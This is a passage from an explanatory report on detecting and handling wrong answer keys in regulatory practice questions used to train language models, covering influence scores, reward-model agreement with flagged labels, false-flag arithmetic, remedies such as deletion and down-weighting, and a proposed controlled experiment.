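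A developer could choose a narrower behaviour, such as answering "Tuesday" for the Thursday signing, and look for the pages that push the model towards it. Some would probably be correct pages about Regulation CC, under which Saturday is not a business day. The developer would still need the statute to separate those from questions with wrong answer keys. The search also has to come after training, and its results may not transfer to other models. Influence scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, and removing examples based on another model's scores was generally less effective. Paulo and colleagues measured misalignment, so their results don't show whether removing influential examples improves accuracy or calibration.

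### Matching a model's errors to known wrong keys

A model that knows the law should reject a wrong answer key, so frequent agreement with wrong keys suggests that the model saw them in training. Land and Bikel found one clear case of such agreement among six reward models, which score other models' answers during training. On preference tests, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. It did not stand out on factual multiple-choice questions.

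The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public data, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They have not released that data, so outsiders cannot check for overlap. Land and Bikel think the developers may also have tuned the model too closely to those benchmarks, and they recommend treating high agreement as a reason to inspect the training data, not as proof.

An exam board could set this trap deliberately by putting an easy question with a wrong key into the answer file and leaving the question unscored. Most honest candidates would choose the right answer, while someone who had memorised a leaked file would give the wrong one. The same question could show whether a model had learned from the leak, though no study of this practice appears to connect it to language models. The drawback is that if the file spread online, the board would have added another wrong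 key to the web.

For ordinary practice questions, the test needs the same control as before, which is a set of equally tempting wrong options that no known answer key marks as correct. Rewording the questions would also help show whether the model memorised an answer letter or learned a rule.

### How many flags would be right

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most of the material is correct. Suppose a developer screens 100,000 practice questions, of which 3% have wrong answer keys. The detector catches 80% of those and flags 5% of the rest. It flags 2,400 of the 3,000 questions with wrong keys and 4,850 of the 97,000 with right ones, so only about a third of its 7,250 flags are correct.

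The result depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody has measured for regulatory material:

| Questions with wrong keys | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 480 | 4,970 | 9% |
| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

Reviewing 7,250 flags at five minutes each would take about 600 hours. A second detector could reduce that number. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would confirm 1,920 of the correct flags and only about 240 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two detectors together would miss 1,080 wrong questions instead of 600. If both were language models, their mistakes would not be independent and the second check would remove fewer false flags.

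The 80% is also an average, and the errors the detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample. It might catch nearly every copying error but almost none of the questions that leave out Saturday. The 600 remaining errors could then all teach the same few false rules, which is the pattern most likely to make a model confidently wrong.

### What to do with a flagged question

The simplest remedy is deletion. In the 3% example, deleting everything the detector flags would cut the share of wrong questions to about 0.6%, but would also remove 4,850 good ones. That loss is small for a rule that many pages explain. For an obscure rule, such as the four-year limit in Massachusetts, deletion could remove some of the few correct statements in the training data.

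Automatic correction is riskier. If the developer replaced every flagged key with the detector's preferred answer, up to 2,400 wrong questions would become right, but 4,850 right ones would become wrong. At least 5.45% of the set would then be wrong, up from 3%. Automatic correction helps only if more than half of the flagged keys are wrong and their replacements are right. Nahum and colleagues' success with changed labels is consistent with this, because they changed a label only when the models assigned a different one with high confidence. Correction by a specialist is the slowest remedy but the best for any single question, since it keeps the question and adds a true explanation.

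Down-weighting keeps flagged material but counts it less in training. If a model's answers match the frequencies in its training data, they should match the weighted frequencies. Suppose 60 pages give the wrong deadline, Tuesday, and 40 give the right one, Monday. The detector flags 48 of the wrong pages and two of the right ones, and each flagged page gets a quarter of the normal weight. The wrong pages then total 24 and the right ones 38.5, so Tuesday's share falls from 60% to 38% and Monday becomes the top answer. But if the detector had learned the same mistake and flagged only six of the wrong pages, Tuesday's share would still be 59%.

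| Remedy | Best suited to | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Rules that many other pages explain | Good questions, including rare ones |
| Correcting | Questions that a specialist has reviewed | Time, or accuracy if a model does it |
| Dating | Law that has since changed | Nothing from the text, but it can't fix a rule that was never law |
| Labelling by source | Sites that are wrong consistently | Little text, but good and bad pages on one site get the same label |
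| Down-weighting | Flags that nobody has time to review | Some influence of good questions, while the error stays in the data |

Developers should add dates to outdated questions more often, because these questions are valuable once a reader knows when they applied. For example, "From 1 January to 31 December 2025, the threshold was $71,900" will stay true even if the threshold changes. The date should go at the start of the text, where models in earlier experiments were better at using such clues.

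### Designing the missing experiment

None of these methods can show how much the wrong questions harm a model. A full version of the missing experiment would train copies of a model on six sets of practice questions that differ only in their answer keys and rationales. The answers would be all correct, partly wrong at random, or partly wrong because of one shared mistake per rule. Each of these three versions would be written in both confident and hedged wording, to separate the effects of tone and content.

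The researchers would need a few hundred rules, because fifty questions about one rule, such as the one about Saturday, are closer to one observation than to fifty. Each rule should be taught wrongly to some copies of the model and correctly to others, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Related rules taught correctly to every copy would show whether the damage spreads. All six sets should have the same number of questions and tokens, since length alone changed which answers models preferred in the mathematics experiments.

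Experiments with real rules would test whether false rationales can influence a model despite the statutes and what it already knows. Using rules from an invented jurisdiction would isolate the effect of the false rationales by removing those other influences. If researchers use real rules, they should first record which ones the model gets right.

If the model simply matches frequencies, the theory makes sharp predictions for an invented rule with four possible answers and 60% of its rationales wrong:

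| Rationales | Top answer | Confidence in it | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Right | 100% | 0 points |
| 60% wrong, spread evenly | Right | 40% | −60 points |
| 60% wrong, one shared mistake | Wrong | 60% | +60 points |

The researchers should also test much lower error rates, such as 3% and 10%, which are more realistic for exam preparation as a whole.

Evaluators should measure accuracy and the signed confidence gap for each rule, use both open and multiple-choice questions, include deadlines for different signing days, and test at several points in training. Testing again after preference training would show whether the model's confidence in a wrong rule had risen from, say, 60% to near-certainty.

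The same six sets would also be a fair test of the detectors. The researchers would know every wrong rationale in advance, so they could measure how many each method misses, including those that all the models accept.
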